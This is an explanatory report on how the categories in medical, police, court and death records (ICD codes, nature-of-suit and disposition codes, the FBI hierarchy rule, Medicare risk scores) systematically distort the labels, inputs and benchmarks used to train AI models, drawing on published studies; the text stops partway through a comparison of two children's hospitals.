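# How the categories used in official records distort the data that AI models learn from

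## How an event becomes a record and then training data

Hospitals, police forces and courts record much of what they know about the people who pass through them in fixed categories. A hospital stay becomes a handful of diagnosis codes, a burglary an offence category, and a lawsuit a case-type number. Administrators created these categories to pay bills, compile statistics and assign work. AI developers now use the same records to train models to predict illness or crime, and as the correct answers when they test those models. Both uses treat the record as if it were the event, but the record is imperfect, and many of its imperfections are regular enough for a model to learn.

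In this report, a *schema* is the fixed set of categories, fields and rules that a record must follow. A *code* is the category that someone enters in a particular record. An *artifact* is a systematic difference between an event and its record, caused by the schema or by how people use it.

Stummer (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems*, uses an example from Germany to show how a doctor's judgement loses its nuance when it is recorded as a diagnosis code. A family doctor sees a patient with borderline blood pressure, raised but not yet high enough to call for drugs. The doctor has to enter a code and picks I10, "essential hypertension", the ordinary code for high blood pressure without a known cause. I10 is the closest code to what the doctor has in mind, and it justifies the monitoring visit for billing. A symptom code, or no code, would bring a query from the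 Kassenärztliche Vereinigung, the regional doctors' association that handles payment for publicly insured patients.

The practice sends the code with the claim, but the blood pressure reading and the doctor's reservations stay in the practice's own file. In the association's database, this patient therefore looks the same as one with unmistakable hypertension. If a research team later obtains an extract of that database, each visit is a row with a patient number, a date and some codes. When the team turns the rows into training examples, the borderline patient becomes a case of hypertension like any other.

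A routine check would find no error, because the code is valid, it fits the rest of the record, and the payer has accepted it. Stummer suggests that the same habit, repeated over millions of visits, may substantially inflate the recorded prevalence of hypertension. That is plausible, but the case is an illustration, and Stummer does not count how often doctors do this.

### What the codes are and who assigns them

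I10 belongs to the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a list of diseases, injuries, symptoms and causes of death that the World Health Organization maintains. Each entry has a short code, such as E11.9 for type 2 diabetes without complications. Countries adapt the list, and German doctors use a national version called ICD-10-GM. *The History of Information Infrastructures* (Bowker, 1996) traces the ICD back to a list of causes of death that Jacques Bertillon, the head of the Paris statistical office, presented to an international meeting of statisticians in 1893. He had based it on the list his own office used. The ICD has since grown to cover illness as well as causes of death. Insurers use it to set payment scales, epidemiologists to look for the causes of new diseases, and governments to decide where to open a clinic.

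Everyone who uses the statistics needs this year's figures to be comparable with last year's, so the people who revise the list have a reason not to change it. Bowker quotes the preface to the 1938 revision, whose drafters said they had abandoned many possible improvements to keep the statistics comparable and to spare clerks from changing their habits. Everyone involved can therefore agree to keep a flaw in a schema for decades after it is discovered.

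In German medical practices, doctors code the diagnoses themselves. In British hospitals, trained coders read the notes afterwards and translate them into ICD codes, often with little contact with the staff who wrote them. Under one of their rules, coders may enter a diagnosis that the doctor called "probable" but not one the doctor called "possible". A doctor who doesn't know this rule can therefore affect whether a diagnosis is recorded through word choice, without realizing it.

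Police offence categories work similarly. An officer or records clerk decides which offence on a national or local list best matches the victim's report, and the totals go into crime statistics and comparisons between forces. Courts give each case a type number, which helps them route it and estimate how many judges they need. In US federal civil courts, the lawyer who files the suit marks its type on a cover sheet before any judge has seen the case. Researchers have checked police and court records for errors, but most studies that measure how such errors affect a trained model come from medicine.

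### Slips, schemas and behaviour

A record may differ from the event because someone made a mistake. For example, a tired doctor might type I11, the code for heart disease due to high blood pressure, instead of I10, the code for high blood pressure alone. Such mistakes are random, and in a large dataset they mostly make existing patterns less clear.

The schema may also have no category that fits what happened. A form offers only "yes" and "no" for a condition that varies in degree, or a list has no entry for a disease that doctors have only just begun to recognise. Whoever fills in the record has to leave something out, and everyone who records the same kind of case leaves out the same thing.

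Even when the schema contains an accurate category, people may avoid it. They may want to get paid, to spare a family embarrassment, or to finish the day's paperwork. These distortions are artifacts just as much as those the schema forces on people, because both shift the record in a consistent direction. Adding more data of the same sort corrects neither and only makes the shifted pattern look more certain.

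The distortions that the schema forces are the ones that would remain even if staff were perfectly careful, had all the time they needed and cared only about accuracy, because staff can enter only what the schema has room for. Under those conditions, their slips would disappear, and so would the distortions that come from money, stigma or haste.

By this test, the schema is only partly to blame in the hypertension case. Stummer calls the case a structural distortion, which is right in the sense that carelessness does not explain it. But the ICD does have a code, R03.0, for a raised blood pressure reading without a diagnosis of hypertension, and a doctor who did not fear a query could have used it to make the record more accurate. A new category for borderline blood pressure would help if the schema were the only problem, but it would do little if doctors had the same reasons to avoid it that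 they now have to avoid R03.0.

Doctors' behaviour can change the recorded causes of death even when the categories stay the same. In 1927 the Dutch state made part of the death certificate confidential. The family could still receive a diagnosis that preserved appearances, while an anonymous certificate with the real cause went to the statistical service. According to Bowker, recorded deaths in Amsterdam from syphilis, cancer, diabetes and suicide then rose considerably, and deaths from benign tumours, sepsis and peritonitis fell. Bowker does not give the size of these changes. The international list of causes was not revised between 1920 and 1929, and people in Amsterdam are unlikely to have suddenly begun dying of different things. The figures probably changed because doctors could now report the real cause without the family seeing it.

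Sociologists described the gaps and distortions in such records long before anyone trained a model on them. In the classic account, published in English in 1967 and in German translation as *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten*, Garfinkel (2000) describes an attempt to learn from 661 case files how a psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose its patients. The researchers could read a patient's age directly from the file in 91% of cases, but occupation in only 39% and education in 35%, and they gave up on income altogether. The name of the clinician at the intake interview was there 99.7% of the time. This is partly because a work history takes more effort to record than an age. Garfinkel's main explanation, however, is that staff kept the files so that they could show, if asked, that they had dealt with the patient properly.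 The files were good enough for that, and a clinician who knew the case could fill in gaps that a statistician could not. Garfinkel also saw that even conscientious staff may distort a case by following a researcher's form, because they may have to answer "yes" or "no" when they know that neither fits the patient. Notes in the margin would not help much, because an honest respondent would need them for many questions in many cases. Hospitals have since begun to employ specialists to make clinical documentation yield more detailed and accurate administrative data, as Pine and Bossen describe in *Good organizational reasons for better medical records*.

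*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) examines the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Bowker and Star write that an ideal classification would sort by consistent principles into categories that never overlap and that together cover everything, and that they had not found a working system that did this. Covering everything is the hardest requirement for physicians, who must enter something wherever the record calls for a category. The ICD's designers therefore provided *residual categories* for whatever fits nowhere else, and scattered "not elsewhere classified" throughout the list so that the uncertainty would not be concentrated in a single disease. The first version had about 200 diseases because that was the most that would fit on the large census sheets of the day. A longer list does not solve the problem. A 1927 manual on simultaneous causes of death contained about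 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations, and complete instructions for the certificate would have filled 61 volumes of a thousand pages each. Bowker and Star observe that people faced with tasks like this do "not do the ideal job, but the doable job". Studies of death certificates support this, finding that doctors have favourite categories, that these differ by region, and that the certificates agree poorly with autopsies.

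### Four ways into a model

Once the records are in a database, a developer can use a code in several ways, and the same artifact causes different problems depending on the use.

The code may serve as the *label*, the answer that a model learns to predict. Suppose a developer wants software that finds patients with hypertension. Having doctors re-examine thousands of people would be slow and expensive, so the developer uses the existing codes and counts every patient with I10 as a positive example. That includes the borderline patient, so the model learns to treat similar patients as having hypertension. The model can then match the records closely while overstating how many people have the disease, and a developer who checks it only against those records won't see the error.

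A code can also be an *input*, which is information the model uses to make its prediction. Stummer gives the example of a model that estimates the risk of diabetes partly from a hypertension code. The diabetes label may be sound, but the hypertension code is a less reliable sign of high blood pressure than the developer supposes, because doctors also enter it when they need to justify a visit. The code may still be useful, at least for as long as doctors keep coding in the same way.

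Some newer models treat a medical history much as a language model treats a sentence. The developer puts a patient's codes in date order and trains the model to predict each one from those before it. The codes serve as *tokens*, the units that the model takes in and produces. I10 is the label when the model has to predict it and part of the input for every later prediction, so the artifact affects both. It is also less likely to be noticed, because a developer training on thousands of codes can hardly ask what each one means in practice, whereas someone building a hypertension model has some reason to ask about I10.

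Finally, codes can be the answer key of a *benchmark*, a standard test on which developers compare their systems. For example, automated coding software reads the notes from a hospital stay and proposes diagnosis codes, and its score depends on how well these match the codes that the hospital entered. If the German patient were in such a test, a system that concluded from the doctor's notes that the patient did not yet have hypertension would score lower than one that had learned the billing habit. The test would therefore favor a model trained on distorted labels, which a sound test might have exposed. If doctors then accept such a system's suggestions, its distortions can enter the records used to train the next one.

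Developers also use records in these ways outside medicine. To train a model that forecasts burglaries, they use recorded burglaries as the labels, and they usually test the model on more recorded burglaries.

Much of the medical research draws on two collections. MIMIC is a series of databases of anonymised records from a Boston hospital, mostly of intensive care patients. Researchers can read the clinical notes alongside the billing codes for the same stay. UK Biobank is a British cohort of about half a million volunteers, aged 40 to 69 when they joined. Researchers can link their measurements and questionnaires to hospital and death records. Staff measured blood pressure at enrolment, so researchers can compare an actual reading with the code I10, which they cannot do with the German claims database.

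## Forms that allow only one answer

Suppose a woman loses her job and sues her former employer in a US federal court, alleging that the company discriminated against her, failed to pay her overtime and broke her contract. Her lawyer files a cover sheet with the complaint and marks on it a *nature of suit* code, the federal courts' number for the type of case. Code 442 fits the discrimination claim, 710 the overtime claim and 190 the contract claim, but the lawyer may mark only one. If he picks 442, the suit enters the statistics as a civil rights case, and anyone who later counts wage or contract disputes by code will miss it.

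The lawyer's answer is correct, since 442 does describe the case. The distortion comes from the schema, which makes him choose one of several true categories. Other schemas rank the categories, so the highest-ranked one that applies is always recorded, and most have a catch-all category such as "other". Courts, police forces and the doctors who certify deaths all use forms of this kind.

### One code for a whole lawsuit

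The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Civil Nature of Suit Code Descriptions* (2026) lists the current codes, about 90 in all, in families such as contract, civil rights and labor. Several codes cover suits "primarily based on" a particular subject, but the list gives no general test of what is primary, so the lawyer decides.

Where the list does contain a rule, the result can surprise an outsider. Code 370, "Other Fraud", is for fraud over personal property. Fraud in the sale of a house belongs under 290, "All Other Real Property", or under 220 if there is a foreclosure. A developer who trained a fraud model on every suit with code 370 would have no cases about house sales, provided the lawyers had followed the instructions. They may not have, because until December 2024 the title of code 370 wrongly said that it excluded property other than real property. The title now says that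 it includes such property.

The categories are also much narrower for some kinds of suit than for others. A suit over a defective product can fall under any of nine codes, depending on whether the product was an aircraft, a boat, a car or a drug, and on what it damaged. Code 890, "Other Statutory Actions", includes suits under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, the Natural Gas Pipeline Safety Act and the Federal Election Campaign Act. These suits have nothing in common except that none has its own code. A model can learn to predict 890, perhaps quite well, by memorising a list of unrelated statutes, so its accuracy would not show that it had learned about a type of lawsuit.

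Court staff can catch some wrong codes. Under the manual of the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York, SDNY (2015), staff should follow the complaint wherever the cover sheet conflicts with it. This rule helps when a lawyer has marked "patent" on a trademark suit, but not with the dismissed employee, whose complaint supports three codes equally well. State courts have the same difficulty. The *NODS User Guide* (2025), a reference for users of state court data, defines a civil case with several parties or causes of action as one case.

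In *Building a Taxonomy of Litigation* (2013), Boyd, Hoffman and colleagues listed every legal claim in 2,009 federal complaints from 2000 to 2008. They left out suits by prisoners, Social Security cases and suits by people without a lawyer. They found 7,415 claims, between three and four per complaint on average, and sorted them into 19 kinds. Most complaints contained more than the form's single code could record.

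Boyd and colleagues then used a computer program to group the complaints by their mix of claims. The program gave each pair of complaints a higher similarity score the more kinds of claim they shared. It ignored kinds that both lacked, since otherwise two short complaints would look alike because neither mentioned tax or securities. It then split the network of complaints into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. The researchers repeated this on random subsamples and chose eight groups, because with nine the results were no longer consistent across subsamples.

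Finally, Boyd and colleagues looked at which codes the lawyers had chosen. In seven of the eight groups, at least 65% of the complaints had a code from a single family, usually the one a reader would expect. The share was highest, at 90%, in the group dominated by civil rights claims. It was lowest in a group of enforcement actions, typically attempts by the government to keep money it had seized in a drug case, where no family covered more than about 30% of the complaints. The researchers therefore put the "error" in the codes at between 10% and 70%.

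The upper figure comes from the enforcement group, which had only 92 of the 7,415 claims, so it is weak evidence about ordinary lawsuits. Boyd and colleagues rightly put "error" in quotation marks, because neither the computer's grouping nor the lawyer's code is definitive. A complaint can have a defensible code and still be grouped with complaints that have a different one. The test could also miss errors because it compared families of codes. A lawyer who marked 440, for general civil rights, when 442 was correct would have counted as right.

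The codes are consistent in employment discrimination and intellectual property suits, but much less so in many contract, tort and real property suits (a tort is a civil wrong such as negligence or defamation). A reliable code is harder to choose when a complaint contains more claims and more varied ones. Boyd and colleagues found that 478 of 509 intellectual property claims were in one group of complaints, whereas the 479 fraud claims had no group of their own. Of these, 332 were in the group where torts predominate and 117 were in the group mostly about contracts. Plaintiffs usually allege fraud alongside something else. If a developer used the code as the label when training a model to find fraud suits, the typical complaint containing a fraud claim would probably be a negative example. The same problem affects torts to a lesser extent, with 261 of 1,939 tort claims in the civil rights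 group.

However, *The Reliability of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts Database* (Eisenberg and Schlanger, 2003) remarks that the lawyers' choice of case category appears, "for some reason", to be extremely accurate. Both findings can be true, because a code is accurate if the complaint really contains a claim of that type. The dismissed employee's lawyer would therefore be right whichever of the three codes he marked, but he would still have given a poor summary of the case. That kind of accuracy may be enough for a researcher who wants a sample of discrimination suits, but it is not enough for a model that is supposed to recognise every suit with a wage claim.

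Boyd and colleagues propose that lawyers give a code to each claim instead of one to the whole suit. The court's computer could then group similar cases by formula. This looks like the right fix for suits that mix different kinds of claims, because the record would keep the combination and nobody would have to decide which claim was primary. It would not help with code 890, where the problem is a missing category. The study also doesn't show how much a model would improve, since Boyd and colleagues compared codes with complaints and did not train a model to predict the codes.

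### How a case ended

Court staff face a similar form when a case closes. They choose one *disposition* code for how the case ended, and it goes into the Integrated Database, the federal courts' main statistical file on litigation. *Settlement as Construct* (Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker, 2024) points out that the code book lists 22 options but does not explain how they differ. One is "settled" and another is "voluntarily" dismissed. Yet parties who settle privately often end the lawsuit by having the plaintiff dismiss it voluntarily, and some courts require this, so both codes are true of the same case. A third option, judgment by consent, may also fit if the judge signs what the parties have agreed. Alexander and colleagues obtained an unpublished instruction sheet from 2007 that defines these codes, but it does not tell clerks what to do when they overlap.

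Hadfield (2004), in *Where Have All the Trials Gone?*, compared the codes for samples of federal cases from the 2000 data with the docket sheets, which list everything that happens in a case. As many as 70% of the entries under the most ambiguous codes were wrong. Many settlements were coded as "other" dismissals, a residual category, or as judgments on a motion before trial.

Errors of this size can change what people conclude from the records about the past. The share of federal civil cases that ended in a trial fell from 11.5% in 1962 to 1.8% in 2002, and many lawyers assumed that private settlements had replaced trials. When Hadfield compared corrected figures for 2000 with raw figures for 1970, she found that settlements had become less common and that judges were deciding more cases without a trial. The result is only suggestive, as she says, because she had no audit of the 1970 codes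 and could correct only one side of the comparison, but comparing the raw figures for both years is no more reliable.

The lawyers' assumption also rests on a residual category. A popular figure is that 95% of civil cases settle. Alexander and colleagues trace it to studies that subtracted the number of trials from the number of suits and counted everything left over as a settlement. The remainder includes suits that a judge dismissed, the plaintiff abandoned or the defendant never answered.

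Some fields in the database are more accurate. Eisenberg and Schlanger also used docket sheets as their standard, because clerks write them in ordinary words as events happen, and because keeping the docket is more central to a clerk's job than filling in statistics. They examined tort suits and civil rights suits by inmates, and found the code for who won very accurate when it named the plaintiff or the defendant, but less reliable for unusual combinations. When the record showed a judgment for the plaintiff but zero damages in an inmate case, the defendant had often won. In the few cases with a judgment for "both" parties, the plaintiff had nearly always won. The same clerks, working from the same dockets, recorded outcomes much less accurately when several answers were true than when the question had one plain answer. I expect the labels to be fairly sound for a model that predicts who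 wins, but much worse for one that predicts settlement.

If the docket is the better record, researchers could read it directly, but for a long time this was too expensive. The federal courts charge ten cents a page, and Schwartz, Albrecht and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The SCALES Project* that a single case can cost $10 or more and all the cases from one year easily millions. They gathered the federal cases that began in 2016 and 2017 into a free database and trained language models to label the events in them.

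Alexander and colleagues used this collection to count settlements again. They further trained a general language model on 11 million docket entries, hiding about 15% of the words and having the model fill them in, to teach it how courts write. For each type of event, such as a settlement or a summary judgment, they labelled between 1,000 and 4,000 positive examples by hand, along with negative ones. They looked for wording that the model got wrong, labelled more of it and trained again, until the model scored above 96 on F1, a scale from 0 to 100 on which both missed entries and wrongly included ones lower the score. Because the labels came from people reading the text, the disposition codes did not influence what the model learned.

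The comparison covered 328,869 cases that had both a label from the docket and an official code. The official codes indicated a settlement, voluntary dismissal or consent judgment in 168,312 of them, while the models found one in 196,068. In 37,915 cases, the docket showed such an event but the official code was something else. Just over half of these, 19,697, were coded as "other dismissal". This fits what Hadfield had found in much smaller samples of cases filed sixteen years earlier.

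The number of settlements depends heavily on how settlement is defined. A voluntary dismissal may follow a deal, but it may also mean the plaintiff gave up. Across 346,916 cases, Alexander and colleagues found a settlement or voluntary dismissal in 57%, but only 30% had wording that showed agreement between the parties. They think the true settlement rate is closer to 57%, because most earlier studies put it above half. That is reasonable, though those studies used their own definitions. The models also needed a residual category, the project's own label for "other" dismissals. It contained 23% of the cases with a single outcome, and most of the 10,159 cases that the official codes had marked as settled or similar but the models had missed.

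Some of the mismatches arise because the database allows only one code per case, and are not errors. About 12% of the cases ended in stages, for instance when one defendant settled and another went to trial, and 84% of these included a settlement or voluntary dismissal. In 733 cases, the docket showed a settlement or voluntary dismissal but the official code was for a trial, and almost all of these cases did have a trial as well. Alexander and colleagues suspect that clerks follow an unwritten ranking, in which a trial takes precedence over a settlement or a later event takes precedence over an earlier one.

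A developer who used the "settled" code as a label would thus train the model on many settled cases marked as not settled. The code would be useless as an input to a forecast made at filing, because it does not exist until the case is over. The labels would miss almost all partial settlements, and since these tend to occur in suits with many parties, the model might learn to predict that complicated suits rarely settle. Neither Hadfield nor Alexander and colleagues trained a model on the official codes to test this. They measured the errors in the records, and the effect on a model is an inference from those errors.

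### Counting only the most serious offence

Any ranking the clerks use is informal, but American police forces worked with an official one for most of the twentieth century. The FBI has collected crime figures from them since 1930. Under its older scheme, the Summary Reporting System, a force that dealt with several offences in one incident reported only the most serious, which was known as the *hierarchy rule*. Hanson (2021), in *The National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS)*, gives the order as criminal homicide, rape, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary, larceny (theft without force or a break-in) and motor vehicle theft. The rule had a few exceptions, such as arson, which forces always counted. Hanson thinks the rule probably dates from when forces sent in their figures on paper.

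Suppose a police force follows the rule in a database with one row per incident. In a year it deals with 1,000 incidents. Of these, 500 involve only burglary, 400 involve only robbery, and in the other 100 the offender breaks into a home and robs the person inside. Robbery ranks above burglary, so the force records those 100 as robberies. Its database then has the correct number of robberies, 500, but only 500 of the 600 burglaries.

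Allowing only one offence per row distorts the totals, but it does more damage by hiding which offences occur together. Although one burglary in six also involved a robbery, the database contains no such cases because no row can include both. A model trained on these rows would learn that burglaries never involve robbery, solely because of the recording rule. Next year's rows would not reveal the mistake, since the police force fills them in by the same rule.

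The burglaries missing from the records are the violent ones, so a model trained on those records learns what burglary is like only from the quieter cases. This can distort comparisons between places. Imagine two districts with 60 burglaries each. If 5 of them involve a robbery in the first district and 25 in the second, the records show 55 burglaries in the first and 35 in the second. Police who assigned patrols using a model that forecasts burglary from these records would send more to the first district, although both have the same number of break-ins and those in the second are more dangerous.

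Real incidents overlap much less than these invented ones. The FBI's newer scheme, the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), has no hierarchy rule, and a force can report up to ten offences for each incident. Analysts can therefore apply the old rule to NIBRS data and see what it leaves out. Hanson describes two such comparisons, published by the Bureau of Justice Statistics in 2000 and the FBI in 2014. The table gives the change in the recorded crime rate from the old scheme to NIBRS.

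| Offence | 2000 comparison (1,131 agencies) | 2014 comparison (6,299 agencies) |
|---|---|---|
| Rape | up less than 1% | up less than 0.1% |
| Robbery | up less than 1% | up 0.6% |
| Aggravated assault | up less than 1% | up 0.6% |
| Burglary | down 0.5% | up 1.0% |
| Larceny | up 3.4% | up 2.6% |
| Motor vehicle theft | up 4.5% | up 2.7% |
| All of these and murder | up 2% | up 2.1% |

As expected from the ranking, murder, at the top, did not change in the 2000 comparison, while larceny and motor vehicle theft, near the bottom, increased the most. The burglary count fell because of a different counting rule. When a thief breaks into several rooms of a hotel, police count one burglary, and NIBRS extended this "hotel rule" to storage facilities. A break-in at twenty storage units, which might once have counted as twenty burglaries, counts as one under NIBRS.

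Removing the hierarchy rule raises the number of burglaries by 20% in the invented example, but it raised the number by only 1% in the FBI's comparison. For a model that forecasts the number of burglaries in a large city, the rule is probably a minor problem compared with the burglaries that nobody reports to the police. The effect can be much larger in small places. The Bureau of Justice Statistics gives the example of a town with two robberies in a year, one of them committed during a murder. The town records one robbery under the old rule and two under the new one, an increase of 100%.

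The old scheme had only a small effect on totals, but it lost all information about which offences occurred together. Analysts can turn NIBRS data into old-style figures by dropping offences, as in both comparisons, but they can't recover those offences from old-style files. Police forces had been able to use NIBRS since the late 1980s, but in 2019 seven states, including California, New York and Florida, still had no force that did. The FBI stopped accepting the old format on January 1, 2021. For much of the country, the national record of crime before then therefore contains only the top-ranked offence in each incident.

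Whether the hierarchy rule affects a model can depend on which database the developer uses. The rule governed what police forces sent to the FBI, which under the old scheme was a set of totals. A force could keep a fuller account of each incident in its own files, and a model trained on those files might not have the same gaps. The two comparisons Hanson describes concern crime rates, and neither examined how the missing offences affected a forecasting model.

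### One cause for each death

A death often has several causes, but the usual statistics count only one. On the World Health Organization's form, the doctor records a chain of events, with the condition that directly caused the death on the top line, whatever led to that condition on the next line, and so on back to the start. The doctor lists other conditions that contributed in a separate part of the form. A trained coder or a computer program then applies selection rules to pick the *underlying cause*, the disease or injury that began the chain.

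An old man with diabetes falls, breaks his hip, and dies of pneumonia in hospital three weeks later. If the doctor fills in the form properly, the underlying cause is the fall. This is a sensible choice for a health ministry, which can prevent deaths by preventing falls. But a table of underlying causes omits both his pneumonia and his diabetes. Diabetes is omitted more often than most diseases because it so often contributes to a death that something else began. Unlike the hierarchy rule, this ranking goes by the order of events rather than by seriousness, but the effect on a model is much the same. If the underlying cause is the only label, a model that predicts deaths from diabetes learns from a fraction of the deaths to which diabetes contributed.

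Counting every combination of causes was once infeasible, as shown by the 61 volumes of instructions that Bowker and Star describe. Computers have since made it easy to store the whole certificate. The United States, for example, publishes files with all the conditions the doctor listed as well as the underlying cause. A developer with these files can count the old man under diabetes, pneumonia and falls. The FBI's old totals never allowed this kind of multiple counting. Official statistics still use a single cause mostly for convenience, since counting each death once makes the totals for all causes add up to the number of deaths.

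The form also fails when the doctor does not know how the chain began or does not write it down. The certificate still needs an entry, which may be only "cardiac arrest", which is true of nearly everyone who dies, or "heart failure", which is the result of some other disease. Researchers call such entries *garbage codes*, a term that covers symptoms, final events and vague categories that cannot be an underlying cause or are too unspecific to be useful as one. These codes work as a residual category even when they sound like proper diagnoses, which makes them more misleading than a category labelled "other". A developer who sees thousands of deaths from heart failure has no obvious reason to suspect that the label means "heart disease of some kind, cause not given".

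The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates how many people die of each cause, reassigns these deaths to specific diseases. For each garbage code, its researchers list the diseases that could have been the underlying cause and divide the deaths among them. They set the proportions using what else doctors wrote on certificates with the same code, statistical models of how causes vary between countries and age groups, the proportions among deaths that already have a specific cause, or expert judgement. If they decided that 60 of every 100 deaths from "heart failure" among old men were due to blocked coronary arteries, they would count those 60 under that cause instead.

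This can make a national table much more realistic if the proportions are right. It does not correct the labels on individual deaths, because nobody knows which 60 of the 100 men had blocked arteries. A developer who needs one label per person can leave out all 100, but then loses more people wherever certificates are vague. The developer could instead label each man as 60% coronary, but the model would then learn the study's assumptions as if they were observations. As with the court codes, the evidence so far is about the records, not models trained on them.

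## Why the same case is coded differently in different places and years

Two hospitals can record the same illness differently even when they use the same list of codes. The official coding rules differ between hospitals and clinics. Some insurers earn more when doctors record more diagnoses. Coders pick up local habits, and the list of codes changes from time to time. If the distortion were the same everywhere, each code would at least have a stable meaning. Because it varies, a model trained on one hospital's codes may make mistakes with another's, even if the patients are alike.

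### A case of probable pneumonia

A woman goes to an American clinic with a cough and a fever. The doctor writes "probable pneumonia" in her notes, gives her antibiotics and sends her home. Her coded record will list the cough and the fever but not pneumonia. Federal law requires American coders to follow CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026), under which outpatient coders code what is certain and leave out any diagnosis that the doctor calls "probable" or "suspected".

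Now suppose the doctor admits her to hospital, and her notes still say "probable pneumonia" when she leaves. The hospital's coder must then enter pneumonia as if the doctor had confirmed it. The federal agencies that run Medicare (CMS) and collect health statistics (NCHS) justify this on the grounds that the tests and early treatment for a suspected disease are much like those for a confirmed one. This is reasonable for paying the hospital, which has done the work either way, but less helpful to a developer who wants to know which patients had pneumonia.

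Under the current rules, in force since October 1, 2026, her codes depend on the setting and on what the doctor wrote:

| Doctor's notes | Codes after a clinic visit | Codes after a hospital stay |
|---|---|---|
| "Probable pneumonia", with cough and fever | Cough; fever | Pneumonia |
| High blood pressure and heart failure, nothing about a link | Hypertensive heart disease (I11); heart failure (I50) | The same |
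| High blood pressure, and heart failure unrelated to it | High blood pressure (I10); heart failure (I50) | The same |

A developer who combined clinic and hospital records might conclude that pneumonia nearly always puts people in hospital, partly because suspected cases at clinics have no pneumonia code. Even a single hospital stay can be coded both ways. Doctors who treat inpatients bill separately, and RACmonitor's *Don’t be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses* points out that the hospital rule does not apply to them. The hospital's claim may therefore list pneumonia while the doctor's lists a cough and a fever.

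The rule also varies by country. American hospital coders also enter diagnoses described as "possible" or "still to be ruled out", but British coders leave out the "possible" ones. A patient with possible pneumonia would therefore be a positive example in a dataset from Boston and a negative one in a dataset from Leeds. Some diseases have their own exceptions too. If a hospital doctor writes "probable avian influenza", the coder has to use the code for influenza from an unidentified virus, because only confirmed cases count as avian. A developer who wanted to undo the rule's effect would have to check how it applies to each disease.

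The woman's heart failure is coded under a different rule. Her doctor listed high blood pressure and heart failure but did not say that one caused the other. The coder still enters hypertensive heart disease, because coders using the American version of the ICD must assume a causal link between conditions that its index joins with the word "with". High blood pressure and chronic kidney disease are another such pair. The coder may treat the conditions as separate only if the doctor clearly states that they are unrelated. I11 is therefore the correct code, although nobody has judged that blood pressure damaged this woman's heart. If a developer used these codes to train a model to tell hypertensive heart failure from other kinds, the model would mostly learn to detect whether the patient also had high blood pressure.

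Hospital coders are also not allowed to record a diagnosis from an abnormal test result unless the doctor has indicated that the result matters. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (Guo, Morse and colleagues, 2024) compared laboratory results with codes. Among 159,985 adult admissions at Stanford's hospital in California, blood tests showed at least mild anemia in 72%, but only 19% had a code for anemia. Doctors probably noticed many of the other cases and thought them too minor to mention. Coders who followed the rules could not have added the missing codes without asking the doctors.

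### When a diagnosis raises the payment

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, known as *fee-for-service*, the government pays for each service, and most doctors earn the same for a visit however many diagnoses they list. But more than half of those eligible now belong to Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a set amount for each member. If that amount were the same for everyone, insurers would profit by avoiding the sick. The government therefore pays more for members it expects to need more care, which is called *risk adjustment*.

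Each member has a risk score, which MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes as an index of expected spending. The national average under fee-for-service is 1.0. The government calculates the score from the member's demographic details and recorded diagnoses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer receives $1,000 a month for a member with a score of 1.0. If her doctor records a chronic disease that adds 0.2 to the score, the insurer receives $1,200, whether or not it spends more on her. Insurers therefore have an incentive, which fee-for-service doctors mostly lack, to make sure every diagnosis is recorded.

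*Coding intensity* means how many diagnoses doctors record for comparable patients, and how severe or costly those diagnoses are. The economists Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton estimated in 2020 that private Medicare plans generate risk scores 6 to 16% higher than fee-for-service Medicare does. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) cites this range as evidence that coding varies between settings. The latest official estimate, in MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), is within the same range. It puts the difference at about 14% in 2024 and projects about 10% for 2026.

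The government corrects for part of this by cutting the private plans' scores by 5.9%, the minimum the law requires. A group of members that would score a total of 100 under fee-for-service scores 110 in a private plan, and about 103.5 after the cut. MedPAC rounds the remaining excess to 4% and expects it to cost Medicare $22 billion in 2026.

These extra codes are not necessarily false. MedPAC attributes them partly to fraud, but also to private plans documenting illnesses that fee-for-service doctors leave out. AI software that drafts doctors' notes may also be adding to them, as a later section discusses. The fuller record may well be the better one, but a model that uses the codes as inputs can still go wrong because the same patient looks sicker in one system than in the other.

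The size of the difference is in dispute. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for an industry group called the Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts it at only 1.5 to 2%. The group has an interest in a low figure, but the analysis comes from the agency that pays the insurers. Any estimate is difficult because nobody can observe which codes a member would have received under fee-for-service. People who join private plans also tend to cost less than their risk scores predict, even before the plan manages their care, so researchers have to separate differences in coding from differences between people. Both estimates agree on the direction of the difference, but the CMS figure is much lower than MedPAC's.

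The risk formula is itself a model trained on official records, and it can make errors when coding differs between its training data and the place it is used. The government fits the formula to fee-for-service claims to estimate how much more patients with each diagnosis cost, then uses those estimates to pay private plans. If fee-for-service doctors recorded depression only when it was severe, and those patients cost an extra $5,000 a year, an insurer whose doctors also recorded mild depression would receive $5,000 for each mild case. That estimate would be too high for the mild cases, even though it was accurate for the patients used to fit the formula. If MedPAC's estimate of the coding difference is right, the $22 billion is one year's cost of this kind of error after the official correction.

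Insurers' coding varies so much that knowing which patients have private insurance would not be enough to fix a model. In 2024, 16% of private-plan members were in plans with less extra coding than the government's cut assumes, while eight insurers had an average coding intensity more than 20% above fee-for-service. The cut also changes only what the government pays, not what is in patients' records, so the full difference in coding remains in the data from these plans that developers use for training. Much of the projected fall from 14% to 10% likewise reflects a change in payment rather than in the records. MedPAC attributes the fall mainly to a new version of the risk formula, phased in from 2024 to 2026, and a diagnosis that counts for less in the new formula may still appear in the records as often as before.

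### Two children's hospitals

Payment cannot explain every difference between places. Guo and colleagues compared 59,298 admissions to the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto with 24,639 admissions to Stanford's children's hospital in California, all between June 2018 and August 2022. The children were similar in age and sex, with a median age of 6 at both hospitals.

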